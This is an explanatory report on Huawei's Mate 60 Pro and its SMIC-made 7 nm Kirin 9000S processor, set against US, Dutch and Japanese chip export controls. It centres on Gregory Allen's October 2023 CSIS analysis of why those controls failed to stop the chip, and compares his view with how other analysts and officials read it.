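# The Huawei Mate 60 Pro chip and Gregory Allen's 2023 CSIS report on export controls

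## The phone, the chip and the export rules in force in 2023

The Mate 60 Pro is a smartphone that Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and consumer electronics, began selling in China on 29 August 2023. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced contract chipmaker, made the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000S, which belongs to the generation of chips that the industry calls 7-nanometre (7 nm). Since 2019 the United States had issued export controls that required companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods to certain buyers. Several of these rules were meant to keep Huawei and SMIC from making chips this advanced, so the phone raised the question of whether the controls were working. Gregory C. Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, examined that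 question in his October 2023 report, *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*.

### The launch and the teardown

Huawei put the phone on sale around noon on a Tuesday, in its shops and online, for 6,999 yuan ($962). Its only advance advertising was an open letter, according to Caixin's *Huawei Quietly Debuts Flagship Smartphone in Effort to Ride Sales Wave* (2023). TechNode (2023) reported that Huawei broke with its usual practice by leaving the processor and network bands off its website, and that it had no plans to sell the phone abroad. Buyers ran speed tests and found that the phone kept pace with 5G phones. This was surprising because US rules had cut Huawei off from 5G phone chips three years earlier.

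Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China that week. Fortune (2023) called the timing a coincidence. Huawei did not explain the timing, and TechCentral reported that the company still gave no further details of the phone at a stadium event in September, which millions watched online.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, identified the chip after examining the phone in its Ottawa laboratory. The processor's die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) measured 107 mm², against 105 mm² for the Kirin 9000, an earlier Huawei processor made by the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Features on the die pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer. The manufacturing process can't be determined from the die's area, so the analysts measured the circuits. The smallest features were finer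 than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those TechInsights had seen in 5 nm chips. The spacing of the transistor gates, the fins that form the transistors' channels and the lowest layers of wiring was consistent with a 7 nm process. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had used N+2, its second-generation 7 nm process.

Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000S as a system-on-chip, with the processor cores, 5G modem and fast memory (SRAM) on one die. In *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, TechInsights described N+2 as the most advanced process it had found in commercial use at a Chinese foundry that could support all of these elements without the newest lithography machines. The phone's memory chips came from SK Hynix of South Korea, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the US sanctions and was investigating how its chips had ended up in the phone.

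A teardown shows only what is inside the handsets examined, so some doubt remained about the others. Hogan (2023), in *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress*, cites analysts at the investment bank Jefferies who thought Huawei might be putting old TSMC chips from its stockpile into some units. That possibility affects estimates of how many chips SMIC was making, but not the finding that SMIC could make them.

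### What "7 nm" means, and how SMIC got there

Node names such as 14 nm and 7 nm began as measurements. IEEE Spectrum's *A Better Way to Measure Progress in Semiconductors* traces them to two dimensions: the gate length, roughly the distance that current crosses inside a transistor, and the metal half-pitch, half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. The two were about equal for a long time but later diverged. When Intel moved to its 22 nm node in 2011, the gate length was 26 nm, the half-pitch was 40 nm, and the transistors' fins were 8 nm wide. Intel veteran Paolo Gargini told the magazine that by then the node number had "absolutely no meaning". IEEE Spectrum notes elsewhere that nothing in a 7 nm chip is actually that small. The names still indicate the order of the generations. A 7 nm chip packs its circuits more densely than a 14 nm chip from the same maker,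 and so computes more for the same area and power.

Chipmakers print these circuits by lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then carve the pattern into the material underneath. A standard formula in optics sets the finest half-pitch that one exposure can print:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the light's wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193 nm light and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a limit of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nm. The tightest wiring on a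 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm, which a single EUV exposure can print but a single DUV exposure cannot.

Chipmakers can get around this with multi-patterning. They split the pattern for one layer across several masks, each with its lines far enough apart for DUV light to print. They expose and etch the first set of lines, coat the wafer again, and print the next set in the gaps. Each exposure must align with the last to within a few nanometres, and a misalignment can ruin the chip. In CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, Matthew Schleich and William Alan Reinsch put the number of passes through the DUV machine at three to four. They add that the heavier use raises energy and maintenance costs. They also say the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, could be as low as 15 percent, though other analysts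 did not share that estimate. The extra passes lengthen an already long process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* lists hundreds of steps for N+2.

Making 7 nm chips without EUV was not new in 2023. TSMC had reached mass production that way by 2018 and added EUV to the process later. In late 2018, Apple and Huawei were the only two companies selling phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both.

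SMIC had already made 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining machines. TechInsights had identified these chips by July 2022, and it judged that SMIC had been able to make them since 2021. Hogan reports that SMIC went from 14 nm to 7 nm in two years, faster than TSMC or Samsung. The mining chips were made with N+1, the process that preceded N+2. They lack dense SRAM, which makes them easier to produce than a phone processor, and Allen says this is why SMIC could sell them first. He also says SMIC started work on N+2 no later than early 2020, before most of the rules that affect it existed.

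### The rules, from Huawei to all of China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. The oldest one relevant here is the Entity List, a register of organisations that may receive goods under US jurisdiction only if BIS grants the seller a licence. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on 16 May 2019. It set a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse licence applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS cited US criminal charges that Huawei had broken the sanctions on Iran and obstructed the government's work, which had little to do with chips. US officials also had broader concerns about Huawei, at first over its 5G network equipment rather than its phones.

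The listing covered American goods, so Huawei could still design chips with American software and send the designs to foreign foundries, which made the chips on American equipment. The Commerce Department objected to this practice in May 2020, in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, and amended the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) to stop it. The FDPR extends US controls to goods that foreign firms make with US technology. After the amendment, a foreign foundry that used controlled US equipment needed a licence to make chips to a Huawei design if it knew they were going to Huawei. Foundries had 120 days to ship chips already in production, and TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips that September.

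Huawei could still buy chips that other firms had designed and made outside the United States, and it bought heavily to build a stockpile. On 17 August 2020 the Commerce Department widened the FDPR again (*Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*, 2020). The rule now covered any chip designed or made with US technology or software if a listed Huawei company was the buyer, intermediary or end user. The stated aim was to restrict foreign-made chips as tightly as comparable American ones. On the same day, BIS added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

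Phone sales are one measure of the effect of these early rules. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. Early in 2023, by Allen's account, it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year, a fall of 88 percent. Its total revenue fell by 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. The phone figures need some care because the second is a target, and because Huawei had since sold Honor, which accounted for most of its consumer phone business, so some of the missing phones were now sold by another company. But Allen counts the sale of Honor among the steps that the controls forced on Huawei, which needed to save its stock of chips for network equipment and its most expensive handsets. Schleich and Reinsch write that the stock of 7 nm chips had reportedly run out by the third quarter of 2022.

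Once Huawei lost access to TSMC, it could hope to get advanced chips only from a foundry inside China. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, citing the company's links with the Chinese military. The terms were milder than Huawei's. The U.S. Department of Commerce set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, and would judge suppliers' other applications case by case. Allen later singled out the phrase "uniquely required" as a flaw. Officials described the listing as preventive. One told reporters that SMIC was mostly producing older kinds of chip and would need an American tool to get to 10 nm, and called the listing "a forward-looking technology redline", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020).

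The most important machines for crossing that line were EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2018 the Dutch government had licensed ASML to sell one, reportedly to SMIC. US law let Washington regulate sales of foreign-made goods if American parts made up more than 25 percent of their value. Commerce officials audited the machine and found that it fell short of that share, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. So the Trump administration turned to persuasion. Defence officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and Rutte received an intelligence report on the possible consequences when he visited the White House in July 2019. ASML's licence had expired on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The $150 million machine never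 shipped, but ASML went on selling DUV machines to China.

The United States had mostly acted against named companies until then, but the rules of 7 October 2022 applied to the whole of China. In a speech the month before, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had dropped the older policy of keeping China a fixed distance behind and said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the new rules by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run AI surveillance. One part of the rules therefore restricted sales of the most powerful computing chips, which matter most for AI, and the other aimed to stop China from making substitutes at home.

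For that second purpose BIS restricted some advanced equipment outright and added an end-use control, a ban that depends on what the buyer will do with an item. A seller needed a licence to supply a Chinese chip factory, or fab, that made any of three kinds of chip, which *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines as follows:

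- logic chips (processors) at 16 nm or 14 nm and below, with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it
- DRAM, the working memory of computers, with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs, but would judge those for fabs owned by foreign multinationals case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such fabs in person, so the fabs lost engineers and maintenance as well as machines. In December 2022 BIS went further against Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading maker of NAND flash, by requiring a licence for all exports to it under BIS jurisdiction.

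Analysts differ on how much BIS wanted the October 7 controls to achieve, which affects any later judgment of whether they worked. Hogan thinks the aim was to freeze Chinese chipmaking at 14 nm. Allen thinks the administration wanted to push Chinese chipmakers back to generations older than 14 nm by cutting off spare parts, software updates and repairs for their existing production lines. The text of the rule refers only to limiting China's ability to obtain the means of making advanced chips.

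Japan and the Netherlands were the other main makers of the equipment, and they reached an agreement with the United States in late January 2023. Japan issued its rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. They added 23 categories of equipment to its control list, and Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) shows that these covered cleaning, deposition, annealing, lithography, etching and testing. The Dutch government announced its own rule on 8 March and published it on 30 June. The government said the chips in question can make "a key contribution to certain advanced military applications". Both countries' rules applied to every destination and did not name China.

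The Dutch rule extended the restrictions on ASML from EUV machines to some DUV machines. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), the company now needed a Dutch licence to export its most advanced immersion machines, the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later models, but not for its older DUV machines. The rule came into force on 1 September 2023, three days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, and Dutch companies had until 1 January 2024 to complete deliveries they already held licences for.

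## What Allen's report argued

Chinese state media presented the Mate 60 Pro as proof that American sanctions had failed, and Allen partly agreed. In his CSIS report he called the chip "a legitimate breakthrough" because SMIC had kept advancing despite US efforts to push it backwards, though TSMC had been making 7 nm chips since 2018. He thought the chip showed that the controls had missed some of their aims, but unlike the Chinese editorials, he did not conclude that they were strategically useless. The controls still appeared to keep China from making chips more advanced than 7 nm at a competitive price, and from making chips more advanced than 5 nm at all.

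Allen relies heavily on unnamed sources. He uses phrases such as "industry sources told CSIS" for more than twenty claims, including those about SMIC's yield, current output and use of shell companies. Readers cannot check these claims, and some of the sources may have had a stake in the policy. American toolmakers were losing Chinese business to Japanese and Korean rivals, so they stood to gain from one of Allen's main proposals, which was to hold those rivals to the same rules. Allen discloses funding from CSIS and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropy that gives much of its money to work on AI risks.

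### Why the rules did not stop SMIC

Allen's main explanation is that SMIC could legally buy most of what it needed. Very little equipment met the 2020 listing's test of being "uniquely required" for advanced chips, because chipmakers reuse machines from one generation in the next. Allen's sources put the reuse rate between 14 nm and the more advanced nodes above 90 percent in some cases. A supplier could truthfully tell BIS that its machine also made 14 nm chips, and licensing officers, who follow the letter of a rule, frequently approved the sale. Some suppliers did not need to apply for a license, because the listing covered goods of US origin and American firms built many of their machines in Singapore and Malaysia.

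Allen cites a Reuters analysis of Commerce Department documents, which found that in about six months from November 2020, BIS approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC and 113 worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei. These are upper limits, because not all the licensed goods necessarily shipped. According to Allen's sources, BIS refused nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced fabs after August 2021. But SMIC had been selling 14 nm chips since 2019, so by then it already owned nearly all the equipment for 7 nm. EUV machines were almost the only thing the listing definitely blocked, and the Dutch were already withholding those.

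The October 7 rules closed some of these gaps but depended on what suppliers knew. Suppliers could ship nothing to SN1 and SN2, the Shanghai fabs where SMIC makes its 14 nm and 7 nm chips. For SMIC's other fabs, BIS told suppliers to get a signed statement of what the equipment was for and to weigh it against what else they knew. If nothing suggested the equipment would be used to make advanced chips, they could ship many kinds of tool without a licence.

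A buyer could therefore get equipment by lying, and Allen's sources disagreed about how often this happened. Some told him that SMIC was buying American equipment and parts through shell companies, and one called the diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant". Others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false and that third parties, not US firms, were diverting the parts. Allen wrote that nobody had offered proof either way and asked the government to investigate.

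Allen was more confident about a different breach. The FDPR's limits on making chips for Huawei apply no matter when a foundry bought its American equipment, so SMIC seemed to have broken the rule by making the Kirin 9000S. Allen's sources also thought that Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote in American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry* (2024) that Huawei had instead bought ten-year licences for the software in 2019, probably just before the United States added the company to the Entity List.

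The attempt to shut down SMIC's existing lines by cutting off American parts and repairs had not worked either. Allen discussed this in The Wire China's *Gregory Allen on the U.S.-China Tech Rivalry*, a December 2023 interview. SMIC had all the equipment for 7 nm working in its fabs before October 2022, and it went on to improve its process. Alan Estevez, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, still expected the cutoff to work. Allen thought it could work only if South Korea, an important source of parts, joined the controls and distributors in China stopped diverting parts. He said it is fairly easy to find out which fab received a huge machine, but much harder to track a component.

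SMIC could meanwhile buy equipment from other countries. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that Allen cites. Those months in 2023 fell almost entirely before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect, so the figures are evidence of stockpiling but little evidence of how well those rules would work. They also cover equipment for every kind of chip. Allen doubted that the new rules would work, because neither country had an equivalent of the FDPR or of the American restrictions on what citizens may do abroad. When Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese suppliers moved some production to subsidiaries and joint ventures there and kept selling.

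Allen used the memory maker YMTC to judge whether a stricter American rule would have been enough. The December 2022 ban on YMTC was far tighter than anything BIS had applied to SMIC, and at first it worked, as YMTC dropped its plans for a 232-layer memory chip. But by autumn 2023, press reports described the company as confident enough to restart advanced production with the help of subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, American machines it already owned, and improved Chinese ones. It had been preparing since 2019, when it assigned more than 800 staff to work full time on replacing American suppliers.

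### Whether Huawei leads China's chip effort

The "steering wheel" in Allen's title refers to a March 2023 policy. He writes that the Chinese government reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and the chipmaking equipment makers AMEC and Naura at the centre of a new programme for self-reliance in chips. He calls Huawei "effectively the leader" of this group, with a privileged position to influence policy. In the interview with The Wire China, he described Huawei as the head of a public-private team and inferred that it would not have launched the phone during Raimondo's visit without the government's full backing.

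The public evidence for the policy was a Financial Times report. According to the summary in China Economic Review's *China increases some chipmaker powers*, the government was giving a handful of companies easier access to subsidies and more control over state-backed research. Tech Monitor added that the companies would no longer have to meet the strict performance goals attached to earlier grants. Both accounts name the five companies as Huawei, SMIC, AMEC, Naura and the chipmaker Hua Hong. Allen goes further by calling Huawei the leader. His evidence is mostly the range of its projects, which ran from chip design software and factories to operating systems and cloud computing.

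Triolo was more cautious. He noted that Beijing had never officially confirmed the policy, and his list of the five companies has YMTC in place of Hua Hong. He reported that a new group under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had apparently taken charge of the whole sector. Scientists had led earlier efforts without much success, and a corruption investigation had hit the main state investment fund, so Triolo thought the leadership might now turn to a state-owned conglomerate, either CEC or CETC, both electronics groups. Even so, he called Huawei "by far the most important private sector driver" of the new strategy. He also cited Chinese media stories that Huawei had tried in 2021 to hire many engineers away from SMEE, the state-backed lithography company, until officials persuaded it to work with SMEE instead. If those stories are true, the government could overrule Huawei when it wanted to.

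Hmaidi (2024) gives Allen stronger support in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a brief for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation and the Berlin think tank MERICS. She describes Huawei as the emerging leader of a "national team" in chips. She cites reports by Bloomberg and others that top officials directly ordered Huawei to take that role in manufacturing, and that it had received about $30 billion from the central and Shenzhen governments since 2021 to build fabs or help other companies build them. It was building or supporting five fabs under other companies' names. But Hmaidi also describes roles that the government gave to other companies. SMEE had been responsible for lithography since 2003, and Alibaba and Tencent were reportedly in charge of developing an open-source alternative to Western processor architectures.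 Companies hide such assignments because they can get a company put on the Entity List, so outsiders can't be sure who does what.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a secret project in Shenzhen to build an EUV machine. Its unnamed sources said that the government ran the project while Huawei coordinated a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. They also said that Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefed senior leaders on progress. Triolo had thought that a job much like Huawei's might go to a state-owned firm.

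In 2026 the reports extended to DUV machines. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relayed a Financial Times report that Huawei was funding China's lithography suppliers and pushing their tools into SMIC. Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, called Huawei "a central organiser" of the effort to build a domestic supply chain for chipmaking equipment. State officials were closely involved in this work too. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that experts at the level of the State Council, China's cabinet, were guiding one of the DUV programmes. Claims about Huawei's own factories have also grown. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) repeats allegations that Huawei controls at least 11 fabs behind state-owned fronts, which Huawei denies. Allen was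 therefore largely right about how much Huawei organises, but his title overstates its control, because the government sets the goals and runs the EUV project itself.

### How many chips SMIC could make

Allen was less interested in whether SMIC could make a 7 nm chip than in how many it could make. He starts with a hypothetical case in which SN2 makes 35,000 wafers per month (WPM), each wafer carries 550 phone chips and every chip works:

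35,000 × 550 × 12 = 231 million chips a year

The figure of 550 chips per wafer is reasonable. A standard wafer is 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 660 chips of 107 mm² before subtracting the incomplete ones at the edge and the gaps between them. The other two inputs, 35,000 WPM and a perfect yield, are much more optimistic. The 35,000 comes from a Chinese broker's 2020 report on SMIC's plans, which gave no date for reaching it. No fab has a perfect yield.

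Allen's estimates for 2023 are far lower. One industry source told him that SN1 and SN2 together were making 35,000 WPM, with about a third of that at 7 nm, and others put SMIC's yield at roughly 50 percent. He does not multiply these out, but they imply:

35,000 × ⅓ × 550 × 12 × 0.5 ≈ 38 million chips a year

Huawei expected to sell about 40 million phones in 2023, half of them with the new chip, so this output would have been ample. It hoped to sell 60 million in 2024, most or all with SMIC chips. At the same yield, that would take about 18,200 WPM, or just over half of the 35,000 target. Huawei's plan required SMIC to expand capacity or improve its yield, and Allen expected both. TSMC's yield at 7 nm had reached 76 percent in 2017, before it used EUV.

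Allen's sources expected capacity across both fabs to reach 50,000 wafers per month by the end of 2024, shared between 14 nm and 7 nm. They were endorsing an estimate by T.P. Huang, an independent analyst who had counted the DUV machines that SMIC would own. Triolo also gives a figure of about 50,000 but cites Huang for it, so the two reports are not separate evidence for the number.

Low yields make chips expensive, and Allen asked whether China could afford them. He assumed that SMIC charged $10,000 per wafer, the price Apple had paid TSMC at 7 nm:

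35,000 × 12 × $10,000 = $4.2 billion a year

This is the cost of buying SN2's entire output at full capacity. Huawei would need a smaller subsidy, since customers pay for the phones, but SMIC's costs may well be higher than TSMC's were. At this price, a working chip costs about $18 with a perfect yield and $36 with a 50 percent yield, and neither would be prohibitive in a phone that sells for $962. China was also reportedly preparing a new $40 billion fund for its chip industry. A poor yield alone was therefore unlikely to make Beijing give up.

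### Why AI chips mattered more than the phone

Allen estimated that the same 35,000 WPM could instead produce perhaps 10 million AI chips a year, even at low yields. He thought this mattered more than the phone. He also thought that an announcement on 27 August, two days before the launch, deserved more attention than it got. The chairman of iFlytek, a large Chinese AI company, told a conference that Huawei's AI processors now matched the A100, a 2020 chip from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. TSMC makes the A100 on a 7 nm process.

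The iFlytek claim is weak evidence that Huawei had caught up. The chairman said Huawei staff were working at his company, and iFlytek had been on the Entity List since 2019, so it had few alternatives to Huawei. Chinese university researchers had tested Huawei's Ascend AI chips in September 2022 and found them worse than Western products on nearly every hardware measure. But TSMC had stopped making Ascend chips for Huawei in 2020, and SMIC could now take its place. Allen expected the Chinese military to get chips from these production lines, if it had not already.

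In the meantime, Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, helped protect it from competition. AI developers write their programs with CUDA, and a company that stops using it has to solve many hard programming problems that CUDA already solves. Nvidia counted 4 million active CUDA developers in May 2023. Two months later, Huawei claimed 1.8 million developers for its own platform but didn't make clear how it counted them. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95 percent of China's AI chip sales in 2022. Allen expected Nvidia's products to stay more attractive than Huawei's for at least the next few years.

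Allen thought that US policy could erode this advantage. The October 7 rules let Nvidia sell China fast processors if the connections between them stayed below a set speed, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. Developers train large models on many chips at once, and the slower links reportedly reduced performance by 10 to 30 percent. Allen's sources expected this loss to grow over time if the limit stayed fixed. The limit does not apply to Huawei, so its chips could eventually perform better overall even if SMIC made them on an older process.

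Allen argues that the manufacturing process matters less than people assume. He cites Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, according to whom AI training on Nvidia's chips had become 1,000 times faster in ten years, with the move from 28 nm to 5 nm accounting for a factor of only 2.5. But this is also evidence against Allen's prediction, because if most of the gains came from other sources, such as better chip design, Huawei would have to match Nvidia there as well. BIS also removed the fixed limit on 17 October 2023, when it began to judge chips by their total processing power and their processing power per square millimetre. Allen told The Wire China that this did a lot to close the loophole.

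### The verdict and the recommendations

Allen was surprised that so many American leaders seemed surprised by the phone. On 6 September Sullivan declined to comment until the government knew more about the chip's "character and composition", and Republican members of Congress wrote that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed". Yet Chinese executives had been publicly discussing reports of a 7 nm Huawei chip from SMIC since July. Allen concluded that either US intelligence agencies had missed it or their information had not reached the people in charge. The evidence for this is thin, as Allen conceded, because officials often know more than they say in public. His underlying concern was timing. If Washington acts before it has good evidence, its allies may think the measures unjustified, but if it waits, Chinese companies have time to stockpile.

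Allen thought that Washington had made the second mistake repeatedly since 2018. He concluded that the United States had "incurred essentially all of the costs" of an aggressive policy without getting all of the benefits. The controls had frightened Chinese companies into stockpiling and replacing American suppliers, but were too loose to stop them from succeeding. In the interview, he compared this with two policies he considered consistent. Washington could sell China almost everything, so that American companies could spend the revenue on research, or it could sell almost nothing and deny China the means to replace those companies. He called threatening to hold China back while still selling it the tools "the worst of all possible worlds".

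Allen said this criticism applied especially to the Trump administration. He did not think refusing more licences would have been enough, because foreign competitors could have made many of the same sales. But his claim about costs is probably too strong. He told The Wire China that Chinese stockpiling had brought forward American companies' sales, which means part of their losses was still to come.

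He made four recommendations without conditions:

- Extend the controls to South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole European Union. Korean companies were supplying parts and training Chinese staff, and Chinese toolmakers were looking for Korean and German firms to make the components that they could not copy.
- Get allied governments to pass laws that let them restrict transfers of know-how and the actions of their companies' overseas subsidiaries.
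- Stop American and allied companies from helping Chinese toolmakers, and crack down on third-party sales of spare parts. One estimate that Allen cites had Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rising from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, mostly in equipment for older chips.
- Pay for better intelligence, analysis and enforcement. Congress was about to refuse BIS even the increase it needed to keep up with inflation.

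Allen also described a more drastic option, in which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could simultaneously restrict several categories of exports to all of China, without warning. Raw materials would be especially important, since a fab uses them up continuously and cannot run on old machines alone. He saw no other clear way to shut down SMIC's advanced fabs, and doubted that even a complete ban on sales to SMIC would do it. The case for the restrictions depended on how SMIC had made its purchases, which Allen did not know. If SMIC had been lying to its suppliers on a large scale, the case would be stronger, because China would then be cutting its ties to American technology as fast as it could whatever the United States did. If SMIC had bought nearly everything legally, the allies would be much harder to persuade.

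## How other analysts and officials read the chip

Many people who wrote about the Mate 60 Pro were surer than Allen about what it proved. Some thought the controls had failed and that Washington needed far tighter ones. Others thought that anyone who knew SMIC's history should have expected the chip, and that the controls were still holding China back. A third group worried more that the controls were driving Chinese companies to replace American technology. Several writers held parts of more than one of these views.

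### The controls had failed

Two weeks after the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis made the most detailed case that the export controls had failed. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued that the rules hardly limited SMIC at 7 nm because it could still buy the lithography machines it needed. TSMC had used ASML's NXT:1980i, an immersion DUV machine, to make more than 100,000 7 nm wafers a month. The new Dutch rule covered only later models, so ASML could keep selling and servicing the 1980 series for SMIC.

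The authors then estimated how much SMIC could make. They had heard that its first 7 nm fab would have 15 immersion machines by the middle of 2024. ASML says the newest version can expose 330 wafers an hour, one layer at a time. The authors assumed that SMIC had an older version and used twice as much light per exposure, which would cut the speed to about 165. They also assumed that each wafer would pass through these machines 60 times:

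15 × 165 × 24 × 30 ÷ 60 ≈ 30,000 wafers a month

This estimate is too generous in one way, because it assumes the machines never stop. But the authors thought only about 40 of the layers were critical, and with 40 passes the same calculation gives about 45,000 WPM. The fab was rumoured in China to have a capacity of 50,000 WPM. To reach that with 50 passes per wafer, each machine would have to expose about 230 wafers an hour, which is still well below ASML's figure. The calculation covers only lithography, and the number of machines is hearsay. Even so, the original estimate is close to the 35,000 WPM that Allen took from a Chinese broker's report.

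Patel and colleagues forecast that, if the rules stayed as they were, Huawei and SMIC would use the same machines to produce a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026, with large AI chips soon after. They estimated that doing without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Because lithography makes up about 30 percent of the cost of a 5 nm process, the total would rise by a little under 20 percent, plus whatever SMIC lost to lower yields. They also expected SMIC to be making significant volumes of AI chips in the class of Nvidia's A100 for Huawei and several other Chinese companies within two years.

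The article ends with a list of 20 things that the United States and its allies could restrict, including immersion lithography machines, repairs to machines already in China, equipment for etching, deposition and inspection, light-sensitive coatings, masks, gases, chip design software and joint ventures. The authors wrote that "half measures will not work", but added that they were not advocating any particular restriction. Dylan Patel explained the reasoning in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. He said that if Washington takes one piece out of a jigsaw, China can make that piece itself, but it could not make 100 pieces of a 200-piece jigsaw.

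Patel also argued that toolmakers ought to notice when SMIC uses their machines for 7 nm chips. He gave the hypothetical example of a customer asking for help with a 36 nm copper line, which no 14 nm process uses. Toolmakers' engineers often help customers tune and maintain the machines, and what they learn matters because the end-use controls depend on what the seller knows.

Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, wrote in its 2023 piece *Huawei's Breakthrough* that a full blockade might put China's chip industry a decade or more behind the leaders. But he added that American chip companies would lose revenue that pays for research, Apple and Tesla would face retaliation in China, and Washington could no longer say that it was not trying to contain China.

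Republicans in Congress wanted to act against the two companies directly. On 14 September the chairs of four House committees (Foreign Affairs, Energy and Commerce, Armed Services, and the Select Committee on China) and six colleagues wrote to Estevez at the Commerce Department. The letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, made seven demands:

1. Create a sanctions authority for Chinese companies that flout US technology controls, and use it to put full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei. Such sanctions freeze a company's assets under US jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with it.
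2. Bar imports of SMIC's chips, especially those that pose a risk to national security.
3. Put both companies and all their subsidiaries on the Entity List, with the FDPR applying to them.
4. Refuse every licence to supply Huawei, its subsidiaries, and spin-offs and successors such as Honor.
5. Refuse every licence to supply SMIC, including for older kinds of chip, and remove all exceptions.
6. Revoke all existing licences for both companies.
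7. Pursue criminal charges against their executives.

SemiAnalysis and the committee chairs agreed that the rules were too weak, but they proposed different remedies. Patel thought the Entity List did little because Chinese firms could set up shell companies to buy the equipment. If he was right, companies could evade most of the chairs' measures in the same way. Restrictions on exporting a type of machine to anywhere in China would be harder to evade.

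Allen agreed that SMIC had been able to buy most of what it needed. His CSIS report quoted the SemiAnalysis claim that SMIC was "lying" to its suppliers, but noted that the article did not disclose its sources. He was less hopeful about the chairs' approach because he doubted that BIS, with its existing staff and budget, could identify shell companies as fast as Huawei and SMIC could create them. His own drastic option, a sudden cutoff by three countries, is closer to the SemiAnalysis list.

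BIS closed much of the gap in lithography controls on 17 October 2023. Allen told The Wire China that a new standard for American content effectively blocked Dutch sales of immersion DUV machines. He expected this to make it harder for SMIC to double or triple its 7 nm capacity, but not to shut down its existing fab.

### The chip was predictable and the controls still worked

Ben Thompson criticized Washington's 10 nm limit as arbitrary in *China Chips and Moore's Law*, an October 2023 article in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He noted that TSMC had already shown that the machines for 10 nm chips could also make 7 nm ones. SMIC had plenty of those machines and had already made mining chips. Thompson thought a phone processor was the next step for any competent foundry, so he did not see the Huawei chip as evidence that the controls had failed.

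Thompson considered 5 nm the important limit because it was the first generation for which TSMC needed EUV. He compared TSMC's launch prices per billion transistors, which rose from $1.45 at 7 nm to $1.74 at 5 nm because EUV machines are so expensive, then fell to $1.31 in the main version of 3 nm. A company without EUV would miss that fall, and he expected its disadvantage to grow with each generation. He therefore wanted to judge the controls by China's capabilities in "2030 and beyond" instead of by a phone in 2023.

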